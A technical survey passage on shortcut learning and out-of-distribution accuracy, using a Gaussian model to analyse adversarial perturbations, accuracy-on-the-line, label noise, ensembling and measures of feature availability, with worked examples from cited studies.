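Adversarial training shifts each training input slightly in the direction that most reduces its margin, to make the classifier robust to small, deliberate changes. It also changes the weights on shortcuts, though it isn't designed to remove them. Wang and colleagues study such perturbations in the Gaussian model. They fit a classifier, use it to perturb the data, fit a second classifier to the perturbed data, and compare the two classifiers on balanced test data.

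The effect depends on how they limit the perturbation. An ℓ∞ limit allows the same maximum change ε in every feature, while an ℓ2 limit applies to the length of the whole change. The least-squares weights offer a simple explanation for the difference. Suppose one core and one spurious feature have means μ_c and μ_s and noise level 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both class means by ε, so after refitting

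w_s/w_c = (mμ_s − ε) / ((μ_c − ε)(1 + μ_s²(1 − m²))).

Subtracting ε reduces this ratio if mμ_s is smaller than μ_c and increases it if mμ_s is larger. With μ_c = 1, m = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, minority accuracy rises from 63.9% to 64.5% when μ_s = 1, but falls from 39.7% to 38.1% when μ_s = 2.

Wang and colleagues find the same pattern for the classifier with the highest training accuracy. When the spurious correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improve balanced accuracy for a wide range of feature strengths. When it is severe, they help only if the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious feature does.

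An ℓ2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Least squares already gives the spurious feature a low weight relative to its mean, because examples that break the spurious correlation count as noise. The perturbation therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious mean than of the core mean, and refitting makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues likewise found that ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve performance, and hurt it when the correlation was severe and the spurious feature was clearer than the core feature. Perturbing the data at every training step gave similar results, but all their experiments used artificial data with two features.

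## Label noise, nuisance features and the link between the two accuracies

In many of the calculations so far, relying on a shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Yet when researchers compare large numbers of trained models, those with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. If this always held, a developer could choose the best model without data from after the shift. The Gaussian model explains both the usual pattern and some of its failures, including one that arises when a classifier fits wrong labels.

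### A straight line across many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, before and after a range of shifts. They converted every accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, which turns 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, the models lay close to straight lines. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a line accounts for, was 0.996 for the shift from ImageNet to a newly collected copy of its test set, and 0.984 for the shift to satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

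The pattern has exceptions. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on close copies of it, but only about 0.6 for sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images.

### When the formula gives a straight line

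Suppose a shift multiplies all the feature means by α and all the noise levels by β. The mean of any classifier's score then changes by the factor α and its standard deviation by β. Since the accuracy is Φ(mean/standard deviation),

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/β) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

The weights don't appear in this equation, so every linear classifier without a constant term lies on the same line, however it was trained. If the noise doubles, the slope is ½, and ID accuracies of 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9% become 69.1%, 84.1% and 93.3%. The raw accuracies don't lie on a line, since the first gain of 13.6 points in ID accuracy comes with a gain of 15 points in OOD accuracy, and the next gain of 2.1 points comes with a gain of 9.

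Other shifts affect some weights more than others. For example, adding equal noise to every feature most affects classifiers that rely on features that had little noise to begin with. Miller and colleagues use this to explain why the line is less regular when they add Gaussian noise to small colour photographs.

A shortcut also breaks the line. Take one core and one spurious feature, both with noise level σ, and let the background always agree with the label in training and always disagree afterwards. Write z for Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy. Then

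z before the shift = (w_c + w_s)/S

z after the shift = (w_c − w_s)/S,

where S = σ√(w_c² + w_s²). The squares of the two values add up to 2/σ², so these classifiers lie on a circle. As long as both accuracies are above 50%, raising one lowers the other.

Weight on nuisance features has a different effect. It increases S without changing either mean, so both values of z shrink by the same factor and the classifier moves along a straight line towards 50% on both axes. The table shows both effects for σ = 1:

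| w_s/w_c | ID and OOD accuracy, no nuisance weight | ID and OOD accuracy, nuisance weight doubles S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1%, 84.1% | 69.1%, 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0%, 67.3% | 74.9%, 58.8% |
| 1 | 92.1%, 50.0% | 76.0%, 50.0% |

Models in the same column differ only in how much they rely on the shortcut, and their two accuracies move in opposite directions. Models in the middle row rely equally on the shortcut and differ only in how much noise they pick up, and their accuracies rise and fall together. A collection of models that all rely equally on a shortcut can therefore show a perfect positive linear relationship between the two accuracies. This relationship is evidence that the models share their weaknesses, and they may all still lose much of their accuracy after the shift.

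### Agreement between two classifiers

A developer normally needs labelled data from after the shift to measure the slope of the line. Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class, can be measured without labels. For many neural networks, ID and OOD agreement follow the same line as ID and OOD accuracy, so a developer can estimate the slope from agreement and use it to predict OOD accuracy.

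Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analysed a regression version of this pattern in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* and found that the two lines have the same slope but not always the same intercept. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) derived conditions under which the two lines match for classification in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*.

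Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are Φ(x₁) and Φ(x₂), and the noise in their scores has correlation r, then

agreement = B(x₁, x₂; r) + B(−x₁, −x₂; r),

where B(a, b; r) is the probability that two standard Gaussian variables with correlation r lie below a and b. A shift that multiplies means by α and noise levels by β changes x₁ and x₂ by the factor α/β but leaves r unchanged. Accuracy then follows the line exactly, while agreement follows it only for suitable values of r.

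Suppose both classifiers have an accuracy of 84.1% and the noise doubles, so that the true slope is ½. At r = 0.27, agreement falls from 76.9% to 64.3%, which also gives a slope of ½. At r = 0.61, agreement falls only from 83.0% to 74.5%, because the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes before and after the shift. This gives a slope of 0.69, and a developer who used it would predict an OOD accuracy of about 76% instead of the true 69.1%.

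To find out which values of r to expect, Baek and colleagues model a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible weights and a random direction at right angles to them. In many dimensions, the random parts of two classifiers are nearly at right angles to each other, so their errors are correlated only through the part they have both learned. If the noise is equal in all directions,

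r ≈ x₁x₂/x*²,

where Φ(x*) is the accuracy of the best classifier. In the example, r = 0.27 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 97%, and r = 0.61 to one of 90%. Agreement is therefore most useful on tasks that a good model can nearly solve. It becomes less reliable under large shifts, and also when a few directions contain most of the noise, since r then varies widely from pair to pair.

Baek and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers on the features of a pretrained image model, using 19 kinds of image corruption. For six of them, agreement followed a line less closely than accuracy did. With added Gaussian noise, one of the six, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. In all six, the noise in the features was concentrated in fewer directions, as the theory predicts.

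A developer also needs to know whether a clean agreement line rules out a poor accuracy line. Baek and colleagues split the deviation of agreement from the line into three parts and prove a lower bound on one of them. For some pair of models, this part is at least 88% of the deviation of the model furthest below the accuracy line, if the slope is 0.8, that model is 69.1% accurate and the best model is 97.7% accurate. They conclude that agreement can't falsely suggest an accuracy line. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because the other two parts could cancel the one it bounds.

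### A lower bound on error when nuisance features shift

Nuisance features affect both accuracies equally only if their distribution stays the same. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies a shift that adds a random amount δ_i to each nuisance feature and leaves the core features unchanged. The δ_i are independent, with means ν_i and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

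Let k be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives non-zero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Bounded nuisance weights.** The absolute values of these k weights all lie between w_min and w_max.
- **Alignment against the shift.** The average shift lowers the score by at least γ times the sum of the absolute nuisance weights, for some γ > 0.
- **Small margin.** No input that the classifier labels "cow" has a score above γ × w_min × k. Let C be the largest such score.

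For any input labelled "cow", the probability that the shift changes the prediction to "camel" is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(γw_min − C/k)² / (2σ²w_max²).

For a cow that the classifier originally got right, this is a lower bound on the probability of error.

The proof compares the average effect of the shift with its random variation:

1. Write V for the total change in the score, the sum of w_iδ_i over the nuisance features. The prediction stays "cow" only if V is above −C.
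2. By the first two conditions, the mean of V is at most −γw_min k. The small-margin condition makes this no higher than −C, so V would have to exceed its mean by at least γw_min k − C.
3. The random part of V has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ²w_max²k. A Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean, says that such a variable exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−t²/(2 × variance)).
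4. Setting t = γw_min k − C gives e^(−Γ).

Suppose all nuisance weights are 0.1, the alignment γ is 0.5, the largest score C is 2 and the shift noise σ is 1. If the shift is Gaussian, we can also calculate the exact error for an input with the largest score:

| Nuisance features used | Γ | Lower bound on error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

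The error rises quickly because the average effect of the shift grows in proportion to k, while its random variation grows only with √k. With fewer than 40 features, the small-margin condition fails and the formula is misleading. Squaring the bracket discards its sign, so at k = 20 the formula would give a bound of 0.92, although the exact error is 0.013.

The bound is also loose when the weights are unequal, since one tiny nuisance weight makes w_min tiny. Stopping the proof a step earlier avoids this. It replaces Γ with (γA − C)²/(2σ²Q), where A is the sum of the absolute nuisance weights and Q is the sum of their squares, provided that γA is at least C.

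Gaussian inputs never satisfy the small-margin condition exactly, because their scores are unbounded. A corollary therefore applies only to inputs whose scores are at most half the condition's limit. In the example with 100 features, the limit is 5, and at least 95.6% of the "cow" predictions with scores up to 2.5 change. Sanyal and colleagues extend the corollary to a mixture of shifts, some lowering scores and others raising them, but they count both kinds as changing the same predictions. A shift that raises scores can't turn "cow" into "camel", so the printed bound can be up to twice as high as it should be when the two kinds are equally common.

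For the same reason, a shift that lowers every score makes the classifier less likely to misclassify camels and more likely to misclassify cows. The constant b in the accuracy formula has the same kind of effect. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy falls only to about 50% even when nearly every cow is misclassified.

### How wrong labels spread weight over nuisance features

A cow mislabelled as a camel still has the core features of a cow, so a classifier that fits this label has to use the nuisance features, as it does when it memorises a correctly labelled minority example.

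The earlier calculation for very many nuisance features shows how this changes with more data. Let a share η of n training labels be wrong, let the core feature be free of noise, and leave out the shortcut. L is again the squared length of an example's noise vector. A correctly labelled example falls short of its required margin by 1 − w_c and a mislabelled one by 1 + w_c. The classifier with the smallest norm then has

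w_c = (1 − 2η) × n/(n + L).

With L = 100, the length of the nuisance weight vector divided by the core weight is:

| Training examples | No wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 13.5 |

When the labels are correct, the core feature comes to dominate the classifier as the training set grows. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger training set also contains more mistakes to memorise, so the nuisance weights keep growing while the core weight levels off at 0.6.

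ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls because the two depend on different sums of the nuisance features' weights. Before the shift, these features add independent noise to the score, and its variance depends on the sum of the squared weights. A shift directed against every weight changes the score in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Spreading smaller weights over more features can lower the sum of squares and raise the sum of absolute values.

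For example, let the core weight be 1, the core noise variance 0.15 and the nuisance variance 0.1, and let the shift move each nuisance feature by 0.25 against its weight:

| Nuisance weights | ID accuracy | Cows after the shift | Average after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features at 0.2 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 100 features at 0.08 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 50.8% |

The variances and the size of the shift come from Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, while the weights are chosen for illustration. The simulation has one core feature, 299 nuisance features and, by default, 300 training examples with 20% of the labels flipped. Sanyal and colleagues trained logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and tested it on clean labels. When some training labels were wrong, larger training sets increased the number of nuisance features used and their average weight, and ID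 accuracy rose while OOD accuracy fell. When all training labels were correct, both accuracies rose with training set size.

However, the simulated shift is unusually harmful because its direction depends on the trained classifier. The researchers moved the nuisance features against the signs of each model's weights, so different models faced different shifts. When they turned the shift away from this direction, the inverse relation between the two accuracies weakened, and the relation became positive as the shift approached a right angle to the weights.

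Slight alignment would not be enough in the worked example, although Sanyal and colleagues argue that it is, since an exact right angle is unlikely. If each of the 100 nuisance features moved by 0.5 in a random direction, the typical alignment would be 0.05 instead of 0.5. The average change in the score would then be only 0.5, well short of the 2 that the small-margin condition requires. Adding features hardly helps, because the typical alignment shrinks as 1/√k. The bound for a shift with typical alignment never exceeds 12%, however many features there are.

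Label noise doesn't reverse the relation by itself. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, include label noise in a regression model on Gaussian data and still find an exact linear relation between ID and OOD error. The shift they study changes the variances and correlations of the inputs but not their means, so it doesn't push predictions consistently in one direction.

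The theorem's other main limitation is that Sanyal and colleagues assume its conditions on the learned classifier rather than deriving them from a training algorithm. They come closest with a proposition about the smallest-norm weights that fit noisy labels exactly. It shows that the largest nuisance weight is substantial if the label noise meets a certain condition, but the theorem requires a lower limit on the smallest non-zero nuisance weight. The theorem's bound also implies nothing about ID accuracy, so only the experiments support the inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

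### Experiments with images

In real data, a spurious correlation can create the alignment that a random shift lacks, because many models learn the same shortcut and the same shift then harms them all. Sanyal and colleagues tested two real datasets with spurious correlations.

The first was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and this link was weaker in the test data. The researchers trained small networks of different widths until they fitted every training label. Across the networks, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

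The second experiment used satellite images in which the region predicted the type of object in 90% of training examples. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5:

| Training | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, fitted completely | positive |
| Noisy labels, fitted completely | negative |
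| Noisy labels, not fitted completely | positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy labels, no added spurious correlation | almost none |

The third row includes models whose training stopped early, as well as narrower and more strongly regularised models. The positive relation held with early stopping, which suggests that the harm comes from memorising the last wrong labels and not simply from their presence. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of early stopping from the effects of smaller width and stronger regularisation. A noise probability of 0.5 is also far higher than in most carefully labelled datasets.

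The last row supports the view that label noise and spurious correlations act together. *Understanding Domain Generalization* reaches a related conclusion from a finite-sample analysis, in which label noise makes ordinary training rely more on spurious correlations. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations without label noise were not enough to reverse the relation between the two accuracies in their datasets. This can't hold in general, because the circle in the two-feature example involves no label noise.

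### Benchmarks where the two accuracies move in opposite directions

Inverse relations also occur in real datasets without added label noise. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks for the tissue slides, using different random seeds and one to ten passes over the data. For most of the pretrained networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The pattern became clearer when they trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. They then found inverse relations in four of five further datasets, including bird photographs and research abstracts from different years.

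Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because their models were too similar. When they pooled all their own networks and kept only those trained for ten passes through the training data, the inverse relation disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. This fits the two-feature table, where the relation depends on whether models differ in their shortcuts or in their noise. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy can therefore discard the one that performs best after the shift.

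The choice of test data also matters. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose audit found most leading OOD benchmarks unsuited to exposing shortcuts, recommend building new ones around events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic. In the later paper *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for inverse relations within existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimisation method to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

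Salaudeen and colleagues counted a relation as inverse if the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The table gives the largest such subset they found in each dataset:

| Dataset | OOD examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
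| Wildlife camera photos | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full OOD set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. For both to be true, models with higher ID accuracy must gain more than three points of accuracy on the remaining 23% of images for each point they lose on the subset.

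In the Gaussian model, too, adding a shortcut can raise average accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on the few examples with a misleading background.

A search through thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models not used in the search. The correlations were still negative, though weaker, even when these models had a different type of architecture. The subsets were also not just collections of hard or mislabelled images, since the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. Random subsets gave strongly positive correlations.

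The search doesn't identify the shortcut, however. In the X-rays, the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and the frequency of some conditions and medical devices, but the other datasets mostly lack such records. Descriptions generated by AI models, such as "extreme weather conditions" for the wildlife photos, were too inconsistent to replace them. The subsets show that models with higher ID accuracy fail on particular examples, which suggests a spurious feature but doesn't establish one.

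## How well the formulas predict trained networks

In 2023 Lin and colleagues used artificial images to check whether combining trained neural networks works as their theory predicts. Researchers add the shortcuts to such images themselves, so they know which features are shortcuts, whereas with natural photographs they can only guess.

### Digits with coloured patches

Each image in the MultiColorMNIST dataset contains a handwritten digit from 0 to 9 and 32 coloured patches. In the training images, the digit determines the colour of every patch, and each patch has its own colour code. For example, the first patch might always be white next to a 5, and the second always yellow. In the test images, each patch independently takes one of ten colours at random with redraw probability p, and otherwise keeps the colour set by the digit. The digit's shape is therefore the core feature, and each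 patch is a separate spurious feature.

Lin and colleagues trained small networks with 64 hidden units from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They also made a control dataset in which all 32 patches have the same colour, which leaves a single spurious feature. The table gives OOD accuracy:

| Networks combined | 32 colours, p = 0.7 | 32 colours, p = 0.8 | 32 colours, p = 0.9 | One colour, p = 0.8 |
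|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 33.7% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 27.8% |

Combining networks helps when there are many shortcuts that can fail separately, and has no effect when there is only one. This confirms the theory's main prediction. It also counts against the simpler explanation that averaging smooths out random differences between networks, since such smoothing should have helped on the control dataset too.

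The networks in the control evidently ignored the digit's shape and used only the colour. A classifier that did this would be right with probability 1 − p + p/10, which is 28% at p = 0.8. The networks' accuracy stays within about half a percentage point of this formula for every p from 0.1 to 0.9.

A more demanding test compares the networks with a classifier that ignores the digit and gives one vote to each of n patches. At p = 0.8, this classifier's accuracy would be 48% with 7 patches, 66% with 14 and about 89% with all 32. A single network does about as well as seven equal votes. Two networks that relied on separate sets of seven patches would together reach 66%, but the real pair reached only 56%, and even sixteen networks fell just short of 66%. The networks probably share many patches or weight them very unequally. Equal votes are only a rough description of a network, since seven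 of them would give 67% at p = 0.7, where a single network reached 72%.

Lin and colleagues also blacked out patches one at a time and found that each network depended on a different set. But they didn't report how many patches two networks shared, and the formulas can't be applied without that number.

The experiment leaves other parts of the theory untested. It didn't average weights, so it can't show whether a shared feature gets four votes when weights are averaged. Weight averaging normally requires networks that start from the same pretrained model, and none was available for these images. If the networks hardly use the digit, the experiment also provides little evidence about core features, whose votes should add up according to the theory. Finally, the theory assumes that each colour is redrawn once per class in a new environment. In the control dataset, the networks would then classify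 nearly all images of a given digit correctly or nearly all incorrectly, and accuracy would be close to a multiple of 10%. The measured accuracies instead fit a separate redraw for each image, so the experiment doesn't test how much accuracy varies between environments.

### Image models whose features nobody can count

For evidence from real photographs, Lin and colleagues turned to the 2021 model CLIP. They compared the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on ImageNet and a model with the average of the two sets of weights. The accuracies come from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022):

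| Test images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as in fine-tuning | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Newly collected copy of ImageNet | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Artistic renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% |
| Sketches | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% |
| Objects in unusual positions and places | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% |
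| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 13 points and lowered average OOD accuracy by more than 4 points. The averaged model kept the ID gain and was more accurate than both original models on every shifted set.

Lin and colleagues then compared the predictions image by image. The averaged model got about 0.5% of images wrong that both original models had classified correctly. Much more often, it was right and both originals were wrong, especially after a shift. The theory predicts such corrections, as in the example of the brown dog on grass.

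This is weaker evidence than the coloured patches provide, because the formulas require the number of core and spurious features in each model, the number the models share and the redraw probability, and nobody can count the features. Lin and colleagues' heat maps show that the parts of an image that affected the prediction differed between models. But one region can contain a shape, a colour and a texture, so the maps don't give a count of features. A feature's type can also depend on the class, since a striped texture may be core for zebras but spurious for sofas. The shifts don't match the theoretical model closely either. A sketch removes colour and most texture together, whereas the theoretical model replaces each spurious feature independently with one that may belong to another class.

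So many quantities are unknown that some choice of feature counts would fit almost any improvement. The results are therefore consistent with the theory but provide little evidence for it over other explanations, such as the idea that averaging moves a model to a flatter region of the loss.

Newer experiments test the broader claim that varied features help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 thesis, joined the features of several image networks and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier did much better on OOD data than a single network with more parameters, and better still when the networks were trained to represent images differently from one another. In language models, this method and three other ways of encouraging variety did no better than networks that differed only in their random starting points, possibly because random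 differences already provide most of the useful variety.

### When Gaussian formulas work for other data

Pixels and words don't follow Gaussian distributions. The accuracy formula still works when many features contribute similar amounts to the score, but an informative feature usually contributes much more than the others, which can make the formula inaccurate.

The Gaussian formula can be far too low or far too high when the noise is not Gaussian. If a core feature has mean 1 and its noise is either +0.8 or −0.8, its value always has the right sign and its accuracy is 100%, but the formula gives Φ(1.25) = 89.4% for noise with the same standard deviation. If the noise is ±1.25 instead, the value has the wrong sign half the time, so the accuracy is 50%, but the formula gives 78.8%.

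Mai and Liao worked out when this matters for a large class of data. In their model, the features are combinations of independent factors, of which a few carry information about the label and the rest are noise. They compare these data with Gaussian data that have the same mean and covariance in each class, and prove two results:

- **ID accuracy.** The two kinds of data give the same accuracy if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The uninformative factors can have noise of any shape.
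- **The learned classifier.** Classifiers trained on the two kinds of data perform equally well on any given test set, including one from after a shift, if the informative noise is Gaussian or the training loss is the squared error. With any other loss they consider, non-Gaussian informative noise changes the classifier.

Least squares therefore learns equivalent weights from both kinds of data, but Φ(M/S) may still give the wrong accuracy for those weights. In the two-class model from earlier sections, the least-squares example with a nearly noiseless background and 90% agreement has an ID accuracy of 91.2%. Treating the background values within each class as a single Gaussian, instead of separating majority and minority, would give 95.1%.

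Besides symmetric noise, the theorems assume that the numbers of examples and features are large and similar, and that only a few factors are informative. They also require a ridge penalty, a smooth convex loss and informative directions orthogonal to the uninformative ones. In simulations, the predictions were accurate with only a few hundred examples and features.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to more general data. It splits a classifier's weights into their average over possible training sets and a random part that varies between training sets. The random part adds Gaussian noise to the score even if the features aren't Gaussian. The average part concentrates on informative directions, so its contribution to the score keeps the shape of the data's distribution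 along those directions, and the score is Gaussian only if that contribution is. Parts of the derivation rest on an unproved conjecture, though the simulations agree with its predictions.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also show that how well Gaussian substitutes predict error depends on the performance measure. In their regression on features with two peaks, the substitutes predicted the error correctly under squared loss, even though the scores weren't Gaussian, but not when the loss included some absolute error. Average squared error depends only on means, variances and correlations, while a classification error rate depends on the whole shape of the distribution.

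### Features that are easy to extract

A linear classifier can use a feature only if some weighted sum of the inputs reveals it. Non-linear networks can extract more complicated features, but they learn some more readily than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) separates how readily a network learns a feature from how well that feature predicts the label.

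They define predictivity as the share of examples that a feature classifies correctly by itself. For a feature with means ±μ and noise level 1, this is Φ(μ). Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature, and they vary it in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature by a constant before adding it to a 100-dimensional input, which changes the feature's scale but not its information. Nesting passes the feature through layers of a random non-linear network, which the trained model then has to undo.

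A model's reliance on the shortcut is measured by comparing its decisions at 900 test points with those that each feature would give alone. The score is 1 if the decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's score minus the score of LDA, which is the best possible classifier for these data.

The subtraction is necessary because the best classifier may also use the shortcut. In most of the experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90% and its noise had a correlation of 0.6 with the shortcut's. The LDA formula then gives

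w_s/w_c = (μ_s − 0.6μ_c) / (μ_c − 0.6μ_s).

This is 0.41 for a shortcut with a predictivity of 85%, and zero for one with a predictivity of 78%.

Linear networks showed relatively little bias even when the shortcut was strongly amplified. The Gaussian account predicts this, because networks trained on 3,200 examples without nuisance features couldn't memorise the exceptions. Adding one non-linear hidden layer produced a clear bias, and deeper networks were more biased. With enough amplification, non-linear networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive.

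Hermann and colleagues explain the difference by approximating very wide two-layer networks with a simpler mathematical model. In this approximation, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any scale. A network of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and mean. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, their means are 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut would dominate once its scale exceeded 1.24 times the core feature's. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes noise much smaller than the means, which would make both features almost perfect predictors. The proof also establishes the direction of the bias without estimating its size.

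The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. If the larger shape was four times as available as the smaller one, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive.

On the Waterbirds photographs, the network relied on the background more than the best classifier would, given how often bird and background matched the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy when bird and background conflicted. The extra reliance could come from the difficulty of recognising the birds rather than from the network's non-linearity. The comparison assumes that the best classifier is always given the correct kind of bird, while the network has to learn this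 from pixels. A bird that is hard to recognise acts like a noisy core feature, which would make even a linear classifier rely more on the background.

### Complicated core features

A feature can be hard to learn for reasons other than its scale. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses core features that no linear classifier could detect, such as the product of ten inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any nine of these inputs are useless for predicting the product without the tenth. The spurious feature might be the product of only four other inputs and agree with the label 90% of the time.

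Two-layer networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With unlimited new data, they eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. The core feature and the shortcut mostly occupied separate groups of hidden units, and the shortcut units remained after the network had learned the core feature. This helps explain why refitting only the last layer on balanced data can work, since it can reduce the weights on the shortcut units and keep those on the core units.

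*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a similar case mathematically. Its core feature depends on whether two inputs match, while its shortcut is linear. A two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut first. The Gaussian formulas have no variable for how complicated a feature is. Treating a complicated feature as a noisy one may describe a network at one moment in training, but the noise level would have to fall as the network learns.

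### Measuring a feature's strength

To predict which feature a network will follow, researchers need to measure strength on real data, and as Fazla and Hashemi point out, existing definitions vary. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose two measures. Their "predictability" is the average product of the feature's labels and the true labels, both coded as ±1. In the two-class model this is the training correlation m. Their availability measures how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that the network learns fastest:

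availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖).

Here g lists the labels for a sample of images. Each entry of K measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries.

We can compute this measure for a linear network in the Gaussian model. Let the core feature have means ±1 and the background means ±B. With unlimited data, the availability of the true label is proportional to 1 + B²m², and that of the background to B² + m². The background's availability minus the label's is proportional to (B² − 1)(1 − m²), so the background is more available exactly when B is above 1. The noise levels don't affect this comparison, although they determine the weights that least squares eventually learns.

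Availability therefore predicts the speed of learning better than its result. With B = 1, m = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.01, the theory of Lim and colleagues implies that a linear network learns the sum of the two features 8.6 times as fast as their difference, which it needs to classify the minority reliably. With enough training, however, it would give the background only 0.022 times the core feature's weight.

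Lim and colleagues measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 using 500 training images each from Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On both datasets, the shortcut labels were more available than the true labels, and the network's test predictions matched the shortcut labels better. But the researchers had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting those predictions, so they weren't forecasting the network's behavior. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. In a test with a known shortcut, a patch in the corner of digit images, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

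*UNMASK* (2026) describes a more direct check for trained text classifiers. The check selects examples that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label associated with it, and counts how often the classifier predicts that label. It then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent. In the two-class model, this means comparing how often the classifier mistakes camels for cows on grass and on sand. In the least-squares example with a nearly noiseless background, the two rates would be 87.2% and 0.1%. The check uses training data, so it can't detect reliance on a cue that always matched the label in that data.
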